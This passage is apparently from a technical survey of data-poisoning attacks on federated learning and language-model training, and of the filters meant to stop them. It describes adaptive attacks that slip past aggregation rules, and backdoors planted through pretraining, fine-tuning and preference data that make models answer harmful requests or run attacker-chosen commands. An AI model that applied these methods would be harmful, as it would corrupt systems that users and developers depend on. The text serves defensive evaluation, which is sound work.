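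Mixing can't remove the error floor caused by heterogeneous data, except in one case that Karimireddy and colleagues found, when a single model can fit every honest contributor's data. The honest gradients then all shrink to zero as training succeeds, so attackers can no longer pass off harmful gradients as normal differences between contributors. A large network may come close to this when contributors only hold different images, but it can't when they would give different answers to the same question.

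### Looking for the direction attackers share

Divide-and-conquer, the defence that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed alongside their attacks, compares reports along a single direction instead of adding up their differences in all parameters. The server picks 10,000 parameters at random, subtracts the average report from each report, and finds the direction in which the reports vary most (the top singular vector). It scores each report by its squared position along this direction, removes the f reports with the highest scores and averages the rest. It can also repeat the procedure with other random parameters and keep only the reports that survive every time.

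Suppose ten of 50 contributors shift every parameter by one standard deviation. Over 10,000 parameters, the shift has a length of 100. If the noise in different parameters is independent, honest reports vary by only about 1 along that direction. Measured from the overall average, the hostile reports lie at 80 and the honest ones near −20. Squaring these positions gives scores of about 6,400 and 400, which separate reports that Krum's distances could not.

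The theory requires the squared distance between the hostile reports' mean and the honest mean to be at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the hostile share and σ² limits how much reports may vary in any one direction. This condition applies to whole distributions. With only 50 reports, chance patterns in the noise can hide shifts large enough to meet it.

The tests on evenly distributed data used 20% hostile contributors who knew every honest report. On CIFAR10 with AlexNet, the worst accuracy loss under divide-and-conquer was 6.1 points, compared with 36.8 for the best of the older defences, so the model ended at 61.5% accuracy instead of 30.8%. With VGG11, the loss fell from 32.5 points to 6.3. In both cases the attack adapted to divide-and-conquer did the most damage, as an effective adaptation should. The attackers knew the procedure but not which parameters the server would draw, so the draw works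 a little like a cipher's key. However, the adapted attack was designed to get as many hostile reports as possible past the filter, which isn't quite the same as doing the most harm, and it searched only along a fixed direction, so a stronger attack may exist.

Divide-and-conquer did much worse on FEMNIST, where each contributor has its own handwriting. Honest reports there don't point in a common direction, so the direction of greatest variation may just separate one group of writers from another. An attacker who could see the honest reports cut accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3% using Min-Sum, an attack not designed for this defence. When the attacker saw only its own devices, the worst loss was 12.7 points, leaving 73.9%. That still beats the seven older defences, none of which kept more than 61.5% under its worst attack. So when contributors' data varies this much, the defence depends on the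 attacker not seeing the honest reports.

Combining repairs doesn't always help. Adding resampling, an earlier form of bucketing, raised the worst loss the less informed attacker caused on FEMNIST from 12.7 points to 79.1.

### Checking reports against trusted data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server trusted reference data, by default only 100 examples. Each round, the server trains on this data as if it were a device and obtains an update g_0. It then gives each contributor's report g_i a trust score

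TS_i = max(0, cos(g_i, g_0))

where cos is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The server rescales every report to the length of g_0 and averages them, weighted by their scores.

Only a report's direction affects its influence, so a report of −68 million counts no more than any other with the same direction. A reversed gradient normally gets a score of zero. Every remaining report points less than 90 degrees away from the server's own gradient, g_0, and so does their weighted average. The final update therefore can't oppose g_0, even if most contributors are hostile, but whether it points towards the honest optimum depends on how good g_0 is.

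The formal guarantee holds for any number of attackers, but only if the loss is bowl-shaped and the reference data and the contributors' data come from the same distribution. The error it allows also grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to reference examples. For a million parameters and 100 reference examples, that square root is 100.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, with 20% of contributors hostile. They also designed an adaptive attack by putting FLTrust's formula into Fang and colleagues' framework and giving the attacker full knowledge. No untargeted attack raised FLTrust's error more than four points above that of plain averaging without attackers. On CIFAR10, its error under the adaptive attack was 20%, compared with 82% for the median. The trusted examples account for only part of FLTrust's accuracy. On MNIST, a model trained on them alone had an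 error of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust without attackers.

On MNIST, 100 reference examples were enough, and increasing the number to 500 helped only slightly. The mix of classes mattered more. The next table shows error rates as more of the reference data came from a single class. Each cell gives the rate without an attack and then under the adaptive attack. All three datasets have ten classes, so 10% is the balanced case.

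| Share of reference data from one class | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% / 6% | 11% / 14% | 18% / 20% |
| 40% | 6% / 8% | 12% / 16% | 18% / 27% |
| 60% | 8% / 13% | 15% / 90% | 21% / 68% |
| 80% | 11% / 90% | 16% / 90% | 90% / 90% |

A biased reference dataset can look harmless until someone attacks. When 60% of the reference examples for Fashion-MNIST came from one class, the error without an attack was only four points higher than with a balanced reference, which an operator might accept. Under attack, the model did no better than guessing. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may fail if an attacker poisons the reference data, and recommend that the operator's employees make and label it themselves. Employees can easily do this for handwritten digits, but a hundred examples can't represent every kind of user.

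### Repeating the computation

If a server knows what a report should have been, it doesn't have to judge whether the report looks normal. In *DRACO* (2018), the server assigns each gradient to several workers, who encode what they compute. A decoder then recovers the exact sum of the true gradients, whatever the hostile workers send, as long as there are few enough of them. Small shifts, reversed gradients and copies therefore all fail, and attackers can no longer exploit the variation among honest reports.

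The simplest version is to have several workers compute the same gradient and take a majority vote. Outvoting f colluding attackers takes 2f + 1 copies of each gradient. With 51 workers, 12 of whom may be hostile, the workers must compute every gradient 25 times instead of once.

Besides the extra computation, repeating a gradient requires workers to have the same data, the same model and arithmetic that gives the same answer each time. That is realistic in a data centre, but Karimireddy and colleagues point out that federated learning rules it out because the data stays on devices that belong to strangers. And if a device invents its own training data, repeating the computation exactly will only confirm that the gradient was computed correctly from poisoned data.

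### Attacks on the newer defences

Most of these repairs passed the attacks of 2019 to 2021. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, then went after several newer defences that clip or filter. They attacked centred clipping, with and without bucketing, and three others:

- FLAME shortens long reports to the median length, then keeps the largest group of reports with similar directions.
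- MDAM combines worker momentum with a rule that averages the n − f reports whose greatest distance from one another is smallest.
- FLDetector predicts each contributor's next report from its earlier ones and removes contributors whose reports keep missing the prediction.

The attacker starts with a report p that would do the damage and an ordinary honest report b, and sends

p + γ · (b − p)

A γ of 0 gives the harmful report and a γ of 1 gives the honest one. The attacker looks for the γ that makes the report as harmful as possible while still passing the filter. Against MDAM, for instance, the limit on distance closely resembles the one in Min-Max. Against FLAME, a similar limit applies to angles, and the attacker also keeps the report short enough to avoid clipping.

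Yang and colleagues report that the framework broke all of these defences, using backdoors against FLAME, MDAM and FLDetector and untargeted attacks against centred clipping. The result for MDAM matters most for the argument about history. Momentum narrows the spread of honest reports, but attackers can send momentum too, and a backdoor may need only a small change. The result for centred clipping is less clear, because the paper describes the rule as pulling each report towards zero, whereas the original rule pulls it towards the previous update. If the experiments used the rule as the paper describes it, they did not test the original.

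PoisonedFL, the attack that pushes in one random direction throughout training, is a harder test. To make its reports look ordinary, the attacker estimates the size of honest changes to each parameter by subtracting its own likely contribution from the last change in the global model. It then copies those sizes. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *PoisonedFL*, tested this with 1,200 genuine devices and 240 fake ones, of which the server drew a tenth each round. The table shows the model's error rate without and with the attack. FLCert trains several models on different groups of devices and decides each answer by a vote among them.

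| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping long reports | 2% → 90% | 35% → 90% | 8% → 71% |
| FLTrust | 3% → 89% | 35% → 89% | 21% → 67% |
| FLAME | 3% → 89% | 38% → 80% | 12% → 28% |
| FLCert | 3% → 88% | 38% → 90% | 18% → 44% |
| FLDetector | 5% → 90% | 34% → 90% | 17% → 99% |

FLTrust's failure is surprising because it had done well against an adaptive attack with full knowledge. The changes that attack made in different rounds may have partly cancelled out, as they did in Fang and colleagues' attack. Geometry may also explain the failure. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the server's update, so its trust score is small but positive about half the time. Late in training, honest updates are mostly noise and may not score much higher. Min-Max, an older attack, also raised FLTrust's error on FEMNIST from 20% to 95% when the attacker could see all honest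 reports.

FLDetector failed for a different reason. It treats inconsistency between rounds as a sign of an attack, and PoisonedFL is extremely consistent. Momentum might do better because it relies on nearly the opposite idea, that a persistent push should stand out, but the tests didn't include momentum, mixing or divide-and-conquer. With only a tenth of the devices taking part in each round, their running averages would also build up slowly.

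Xie and colleagues tried a defence designed to stop their own attack. It looks for devices whose reports keep the same pattern of signs. The attacker got around it by flipping a small share of the signs at random each round, which weakened the attack only slightly.

FoundationFL, a defence from 2025, rests on the claim that new aggregation rules are unnecessary. The server adds synthetic updates to the ones it receives and then applies an existing rule such as the median or the trimmed mean. If 24 of 50 reports are hostile and the server adds 50 synthetic ones close to the honest average, the hostile share falls from 48% to 24%. But the honest average is hard to find. If the server builds the synthetic updates from the contributors' reports, the procedure is itself an aggregation rule. It may do better than the plain median on typical attacks, but the lower bound of f/(n − 2f) on κ still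 applies in the worst case. If the server builds them from trusted data, the defence depends on that data much as FLTrust does.

### What each repair relies on

| Repair | Main assumption | Hardest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | The same contributors return, and the hostile ones stay the same | Backdoors against MDAM by Yang and colleagues |
| Centred clipping | The clipping radius suits the honest spread | Yang and colleagues' untargeted attack, possibly on a different version |
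| Bucketing | Attackers are few enough that mixing doesn't give them a majority | Small shifts and reversed gradients, which left 36–43% accuracy on MNIST |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing | The server knows a limit on f, and honest reports are a majority | The same attacks, which left 70–79%; none targeted the mixing |
| Divide-and-conquer | Honest reports have no dominant direction of their own | Min-Sum with full knowledge on FEMNIST, which left 7% |
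| FLTrust | The reference data is clean and representative | PoisonedFL, which raised the error to 67–95% |
| *DRACO* | Workers share data and can repeat the work exactly | More hostile workers than the redundancy allows, or poisoned data |
| Synthetic updates | The server can place them near the honest average | Attacks that also shift the reports used to build them |

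## How should a filter be tested?

FLTrust withstood its designers' adaptive attack in 2020, but the same filter failed against PoisonedFL four years later. A test result depends on the attacker as much as on the filter. A test overstates a filter's strength if the attack doesn't take the filter into account, and understates it if the attacker has more devices or knowledge than anyone could get.

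### Attacks that ignore the filter

A common defence for models that learn from outside data is data sanitisation, which removes odd-looking examples before training. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such filters. Some flagged examples far from their nearest neighbours, and others flagged examples that the model fitted badly. Older attacks that ignored the filters failed, but the paper's new attacks, which took the filters into account, succeeded with poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training data. They raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

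The new attacks treat the filter as a constraint. The attacker looks for the poisoned examples D_p that

maximise E(D_clean ∪ D_p), subject to every example in D_p passing the filter

where E is the test error of a model trained on that data. An exact search would have to retrain the model for every candidate, so Koh and his co-authors developed three cheaper approximations. They also placed the poisoned examples close together. Among 1,000 genuine emails, 30 nearly identical poisoned ones each have 29 very close neighbours, so a nearest-neighbour filter finds nothing odd about them. Identical reports get past Krum for the same reason.

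Researchers who study adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a finished classifier) have had the same trouble with their defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model (the agreed list of what an attacker can know and do). In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the designers had attempted adaptive tests. Some of the attack strategies worked on several defences, but no single one would have beaten all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each attack must be carefully tuned to the defence.

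A designer's statement that their filter survived an adaptive attack is fairly weak evidence that the filter is robust. The designer wants the filter to survive and has little reason to keep looking for an attack that works once the first few attempts have failed.

### What counts as an adaptive attacker

The term also means different things in different papers. Krauß, König and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, found no common definition among papers on filters for federated learning, and some papers gave none at all. The usual approach trains the hostile model to minimise

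α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_stealth

where L_attack measures how far the model is from doing what the attacker wants, L_stealth measures how odd it looks to the filter, and the tester picks α by hand. The backdoor attack in *A Little Is Enough* has this form.

When α is fixed, a filter can pass the test just because the tester chose α badly. Suppose there is one parameter, its honest value is 0, the attacker would like to send 10, and the filter accepts anything up to 2. If both losses are squared distances, the attacker minimises α(x − 10)² + (1 − α)x², and the solution is x = 10α. With α = 0.3 the attacker sends 3, which the filter rejects. With α = 0.1 it sends 1, only half of what the filter would accept. The attacker sends the full 2 only if α = 0.2, and the tester has to find that value by trial and error.

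Krauß and colleagues propose a method called AutoAdapt, which states the filter's limit directly, here x ≤ 2, and adjusts the penalty as it goes. In the example, the attacker minimises

(x − 10)² + (ρ/2)(x − 2)² + λ(x − 2)

and after each attempt adds ρ(x − 2) to λ. With ρ = 2 and λ starting at 0, the successive solutions are 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and they go on approaching 2. This technique, the augmented Lagrangian, can also handle several limits at once, which matters for filters that check both the length and the direction of a report. It made tests of federated learning defences 15 times faster.

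AutoAdapt automates only the balancing, so it doesn't refute the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Somebody still has to work out which limits the filter imposes, and in many filters these depend on honest reports that the attacker can only estimate. Running AutoAdapt also wouldn't by itself reveal an unexpected failure, such as that of the check on clean examples when the hostile reports were enormous. AutoAdapt is a better minimum standard than a hand-picked α, but a filter that survives it may still have a weakness that nobody wrote down as a constraint.

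### Attackers stronger than any that could exist

Most of the experiments described so far used 10 to 100 contributors, of whom a tenth to nearly half were hostile. Often, all the contributors took part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues, who consider such a high proportion of hostile contributors unrealistic when the contributors are phones, ran larger tests.

| Dataset | Devices | Drawn each round | Rounds |
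|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 |

Their attackers knew the filter. Those who could manipulate updates trained the model to increase its loss, then simulated the server's rule to find the update length that did the most damage. Those who could only poison data chose how many mislabelled examples to use based on the server's rule.

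The tests covered MultiKrum, the trimmed mean and norm-bounding, which shortens any update longer than a set limit and then averages the updates. At the shares the paper considers realistic (0.1% of devices for poisoned data and 0.01% for manipulated updates), no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one point under any of these rules. The same was true in most settings when 1% of devices were hostile. In a longer test, 0.1% of devices sent manipulated updates for 5,000 rounds. Accuracy was unaffected under MultiKrum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points under norm-bounding. Norm-bounding needs hardly more computation than averaging, so the paper questions whether operators need the rules that require more. It also found that capping how much data each device may contribute is an effective defence against poisoned data.

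These results are strong for FEMNIST but harder to interpret for the other two datasets. With 1,000 devices, 0.01% is a tenth of a device, and with 5,000 it is half a device. Presumably each device drawn had a small chance of being hostile, in which case the test measured occasional isolated attacks. All the attacks were untargeted, so the results don't cover backdoors.

The paper's main claim changed between versions. The abstract of August 2021 said that federated learning is highly robust in practice "even without any defenses", while the revised abstract says it is highly robust "even when using simple, low-cost defenses". The second claim has better support. According to the published version's introduction, manipulated updates from 0.01% of devices cut FEMNIST accuracy by ten points under plain averaging, which is too large a loss to call the system highly robust. The results section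 puts that loss at about two points. It puts the loss from 0.1% poisoned data at about five points, compared with two in the introduction. Under either set of figures, a simple defence removes most of the damage.

### Fake accounts

The realistic shares are based on the cost of real devices. At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service keeps out fake participants. They argue that if an attacker can run millions of fake accounts, the provider should improve its identity checks before deploying federated learning.

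Xie and colleagues challenged this assumption with PoisonedFL, which used one fake device for every five genuine ones. About 17% of all devices were therefore hostile, roughly 1,700 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for manipulated updates. A service with a billion phones would need 200 million fakes to match that ratio. Buying them as hardware would cost $5 billion. Running them as software would cost far less, if the service accepted them.

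Neither experiment involved a real service's checks, so the dispute depends on how hard it is to get a fake account accepted. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves cite a news report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, which suggests that fakes are easy to create but also that a large service can catch many of them. An app that verifies each phone's hardware has good reason to test its filter against small shares of fake accounts, but a website that lets anyone sign up and vote on answers should assume 10% or 20%.

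### Share or number?

Both sides of this dispute measure the attacker by the share of the dataset it poisons. For text from the public web, a fixed share may be the wrong measure, because it implies that the amount of poison grows with the dataset. For example, 0.1% of a dataset of 260 billion tokens (word fragments) is 260 million tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, held the number of poisoned documents fixed instead. In a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, they trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained the start of a genuine document, followed by a trigger and then random tokens. The aim was to make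 the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appears in its input.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up just 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The same pattern held in fine-tuning. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. But in another test with 1,000 examples, the number needed rose from 20 to 90 when the authors made the training steps 16 times smaller.

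A simple account of training makes the result less surprising. If the model sees each example once, each example moves the parameters by roughly the same amount regardless of dataset size. More clean text adds more training steps, but those steps weaken a backdoor only if they counteract it, and clean text doesn't contain the trigger. An untargeted attacker lacks this advantage because they are trying to undo what the model learns from the clean examples.

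In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured that second case by mixing random poison into language models' training data and testing the models on clean text. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, rose by a fraction of about C·ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share. The fitted constants C and a vary with model size and training time. The poisoned share is therefore still a reasonable measure of general damage, but a backdoor may depend on the number of poisoned items.

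*SilentCall* (2026) also supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, though the number needed can be well above 250. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a four-billion-parameter model, intended to install a backdoor for hidden misuse of software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues.

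*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more harmful backdoor, which makes an AI agent run a command of the attacker's choosing on the user's computer. Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough to implant it, and it survived three further stages of training on clean data. With the more effective of two triggers, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 13% of prompts for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. The largest model still produced the command on some prompts when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned. That is about 500,000 tokens, compared with about 420,000 in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. All the models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't show whether success depends on the share of poisoned data or the absolute amount. It does suggest that larger models are easier to poison.

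### What a near-constant number means for filters

Souly and colleagues did not test any data filter, and Anthropic limits their finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. A filter that looks for unnatural text might well catch documents that end in hundreds of random tokens, but an attacker who knew about the filter would write different documents.

If the number of surviving poisoned documents determines the outcome, a filter has to catch a larger fraction of the poison as the attacker submits more. To leave only 100 poisoned documents, it must catch 90% of 1,000 or 99% of 10,000. False alarms also grow with the dataset. If 260 billion tokens make up 260 million documents, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of genuine documents will produce 2.6 million false alarms while looking for 250 poisoned ones. The theory of aggregation rules doesn't capture this risk. At a poisoned share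 of 0.00016%, the lower bound on the robustness coefficient κ is less than two millionths, so a rule could stay very close to the honest average at every step and still fail to prevent the backdoor.

The attacker has to post far more than the attack needs, because most of what people post never reaches a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that 0.13% of comments planted on web pages would get in. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would require comments on about 190,000 pages, which is a lot of work for one person but not for a program. Existing text extraction and quality filtering removed hostile comments about as often as ordinary ones.

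A language model that reads the dataset may do better. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how concerning each training sample looked. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the top rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three top-rated samples was. The paper argues, reasonably, that finding one poisoned sample is enough to start an investigation. But 3% is about 20,000 times the poisoned share of the largest model's training data in the 250-document study. A fair test would also include samples written to get past Haiku.

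*Phantom Transfer* (2026) varies what the defender knows, rather than what the attacker knows. One set of filters looks for poisoning in general, and another is given the exact attack and its target. According to its title, poisoning "can Survive Data-Level Defences". If a filter fails even with that information, a version with less is unlikely to do better. The paper also includes a control that removes 10% of the data at random, which shows how much of a filter's apparent benefit comes from having less data.

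Some defences don't try to find the poison. One divides the dataset into parts, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote, so that each poisoned item can corrupt only one vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that the number of poisoned examples any defence can tolerate is at most proportional to the size of the dataset divided by the number of clean examples needed to learn the task. For a dataset of a million and a task that takes 1,000 examples to learn, that ratio is 1,000. Voting would come close to the limit if each model learned from as few examples as possible. Training a thousand separate large language models is impractical, so voting suits smaller classifiers. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* instead uses dates to measure how long before training an attack began and how long it lasted. This can give some protection against any number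 of poisoned items, provided the attack was short.

### Testing a trimmed mean

The tester should define the attacker before seeing any results. Suppose a server receives 50 reports a round and uses the trimmed mean, dropping the ten lowest and ten highest values for each parameter. If anyone can open an account, ten hostile reports out of 50 is a sensible assumption. If the service verifies its phones, a hostile report may arrive only once in 200 rounds, and the tester should run that case too. In both cases, the attacker knows the rule and how many values the server drops. The tester then runs one version in which the attacker also sees the honest reports and another in which it sees only its own devices.

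The next step is to write the rule into the attacker's objective. The attacker chooses its ten reports to maximise

‖x̄_S − F(x_1, …, x_50)‖

where x̄_S is the honest average and F is the trimmed mean. Most rules require a search, but here there is an exact answer for each parameter. Lowering a report can never raise the trimmed mean, so the lowest result comes from putting all ten hostile values below every honest one. The server then drops the hostile values along with the ten highest honest ones, and averages the lowest 30 of the 40 honest values. If honest values follow a bell curve, this average is about 0.42 standard deviations below the honest mean. Attacks that weren't designed for the trimmed mean do less.

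| What the ten attackers send | Shift in the result (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Five values far below the honest ones, five far above | 0 |
| The shift given by the formula in *A Little Is Enough* (0.25) | 0.08 |
| A shift of 1 | 0.31 |
| Any values beyond all the honest ones, on the same side | 0.42 |

A tester who used only the second attack would underestimate the possible shift by a factor of five. An attacker who sees only their own devices does worse than the attacker in the last row, because they sometimes misjudge which way honest training is going. If they get the direction right for 76% of parameters, as Fang and colleagues' attacker did in one test, the average harmful shift falls to about 0.22.

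How much a shift of 0.42 standard deviations matters depends on the spread of honest reports, so the tester has to vary that spread too. The earlier parameter has a true gradient of 0.01. If honest reports have a standard deviation of 0.05, the attack moves the update to about −0.011, which has the wrong sign. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the update is about 0.0015 and training still makes slow progress. The sign changes when the standard deviation is about 2.4 times the gradient. Changing the batch size varies the noise, but the tester should also vary how much the contributors' data differs. Shejwalkar and colleagues used the same setting to split all three datasets among contributors, so their results cover only one degree of difference on each.

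Then comes the cost of the filter when nobody attacks. If 45 of 50 honest contributors report 0 and five report 1, the honest average is 0.1, but the trimmed mean is 0, and whatever the five had to teach the model is lost. In the CIFAR10 experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the rules reached these accuracies without an attack:

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Averaging, norm-bounding, trimmed mean | 86.6% |
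| MultiKrum | 86.2% |
| Geometric median | 84.6% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | 81.1% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Bulyan therefore lowered accuracy more when there was no attack than the realistic attacks did on an unprotected server, where accuracy never fell below 82.9%. The trimmed mean did not lower accuracy when there was no attack, but this depends on how many values it drops. A server that allows for very few attackers drops few values, so its trimmed mean is almost a plain average.

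Finally, the tester trains complete models under every attack and reports the worst result for each kind of attacker. The 0.42 is the largest possible shift in a single round, but the attack that produces it may not do the most damage over a whole run. The tests should therefore include an attacker that keeps pushing in one direction, as PoisonedFL does, and should measure backdoors separately. For classifiers attacked after training, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends counting the most successful attack on each image. A poisoner can't choose a different attack for each image, because everyone gets the same trained model, so the right figure is the result of the worst complete run.

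Two checks can reveal a faulty test. First, an attacker with more knowledge should do at least as much damage as one with less, apart from chance differences between runs. Second, the trimmed mean should fail badly when there are more attackers than it allows for. If 11 attackers each send a value 100 standard deviations below the honest mean, one of these values survives the trimming and moves the result by more than three standard deviations. If accuracy barely changes under this attack, the fault is probably in the attack code. Any later change to the filter, even dropping 12 values instead of ten, requires a new attack and new runs.

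## Can poisoned preference labels be filtered out?

The trimmed mean can discard a hostile report because the numbers in it are extreme. A preference label has only two possible values, so no filter can recognise a false label from its value alone.

### What poisoned labels have done

Rando and Tramèr (2024), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, poisoned RLHF data to plant a backdoor that makes the model give a harmful answer to any request containing a trigger. They found this backdoor significantly harder to plant than earlier ones, but a reward model that has learned the trigger responds to it consistently. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested a poisoned reward model from Rando and Tramèr's laboratory. The model's name suggests that 10% of its data was poisoned. Adding the trigger reversed the model's preference on 92.5% of the pairs it ranked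 correctly without the trigger.

*Best-of-Venom* (2024) used preference data to change the sentiment a model expressed about a chosen subject. The attacker added 2,000 pairs to HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations in which raters chose between two replies, so that 4.6% of the combined data was poisoned. In half of the added pairs, the attacker ranked a reply with the desired sentiment above one that raters had rejected. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) ran two types of attack on 22 models. Larger models were not always more resistant, the effect had a log-linear relationship to the poisoned share, and it spread to triggers that were not in the poisoned data.

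A model can learn a poisoned preference without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained two models with DPO on HH-RLHF pairs, 10% of them poisoned. The two answers in each poisoned pair gave similar information, but the preferred one also expressed a negative attitude to AI. Both models learned to favour the attacker's answer on nearly all of these pairs, but the attitude carried over only partly to the text they wrote. Their benchmark scores still improved, so an operator watching the benchmark would not have noticed a problem.

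The choice of which preference pairs to poison can matter more than the share poisoned. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found 32 safety-related features in a reward model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. It then scored about 102,000 pairs by how much more safety the preferred answer showed than the rejected one, and flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs. The table compares this with flipping random pairs and with flipping pairs chosen by the gap between the two answers' rewards. Each cell gives the safety score and then the general chat score of a one-billion-parameter reward model. Without flips, the model scored 92.3 and 89.4.

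| Labels flipped | Random pairs | Chosen by reward gap | Chosen by safety features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 93.2 / 91.9 | 89.9 / 88.8 | 83.1 / 89.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 / 89.9 | 86.1 / 79.6 | 79.7 / 89.1 |
| 5% | 92.8 / 84.1 | 77.7 / 57.5 | 71.8 / 91.3 |

About 510 well-chosen flips lowered the safety score by nine points and barely lowered the chat score, while ten times as many random flips left safety unchanged. Attackers can also reduce the number of flips an existing attack needs. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) uses convex optimisation to look for a dataset that has fewer flips than the original poisoned one but produces the same reward model.

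### Poison spread over several training stages

Before preference training, developers usually train a language model on example answers to teach it to follow instructions (supervised fine-tuning). In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both stages. Of the 24,500 fine-tuning examples, 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The attacker added a trigger phrase to some of these requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusals (2%) was enough to make the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

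Clean preference training then brought this rate close to zero with both DPO and PPO (a common algorithm for training against a reward model), so an operator would conclude that the backdoor was gone. But the backdoor came back when the attacker also flipped some preference labels on prompts with the trigger. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model after DPO.

| Refusals poisoned | Preference pairs flipped | Triggered requests that succeeded |
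|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0 | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting the poison between two datasets, at 0.5% and 1%, is more effective than poisoning 1.5% of preference pairs. They treat these budgets as equal, but the percentages are of different datasets, so the numbers of poisoned examples differ. The 0.5% of refusals is only about 22 examples.

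With PPO, flipping 5% of the reward model's preference pairs had almost no effect on its own. Combined with 2% poisoned refusals, it revived the backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest. Testing each dataset separately would have missed the attack. Sanderson and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, DPO and PPO in sequence. A clean DPO stage suppressed the fine-tuning backdoor so well that a poisoned reward model could not revive it, but a backdoor planted during DPO survived into PPO. Clean data at one stage can therefore act as a filter for earlier poison, but not a dependable one if later data is poisoned too.

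Some developers avoid preference labels by using automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this leaves an attacker no labels to flip. However, an attacker can still poison the training examples. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) planted a backdoor in this kind of training by adding a small amount of poisoned data.

### Looking for the poisoned pairs

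Shi and colleagues used a safety score to choose which labels to flip, and the same score could also help to find the flipped labels. Flipping a label swaps the preferred and rejected answers, which reverses the sign of the score. The attacker flips the highest-scoring pairs, so they become the lowest-scoring ones, which their cleaning procedure removes.

Shi and colleagues tested this procedure only on the original data, where it removed ordinary labelling mistakes. Removing 4% of the pairs raised the larger model's safety score from 94.9 to 96.5, but removing 10% raised it only to 95.8. They suggest that heavier removal discards rare borderline cases that the model learns from. A defender under attack would also have to learn the safety features from data that already contains flips. An attacker who knew the score could flip pairs that score near zero, since flipping them hardly changes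 their rank, though such flips would probably do less harm.

Checking for false labels also fails if honest raters supply the label the attacker wants. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) showed this for image-generating models in *The Alignment Illusion*. The attacker slightly alters a harmless picture so that it still looks normal, but the reward model's image encoder gives it the features of a forbidden concept. The attacker then submits it alongside a worse-looking picture. Raters prefer the altered one, and the reward model learns to prefer the concept. This version requires the attacker to know the encoder, which is often public. Across several goals and training methods, the attacks succeeded up to 97% of the time. Duan and colleagues argue that the usual quality checks would miss these pairs. Testing raters on questions with known answers would not catch them because the raters are honest,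 and filters that select pairs with a clear preference would keep them because one picture is plainly better.

### Choosing labels as choosing vectors

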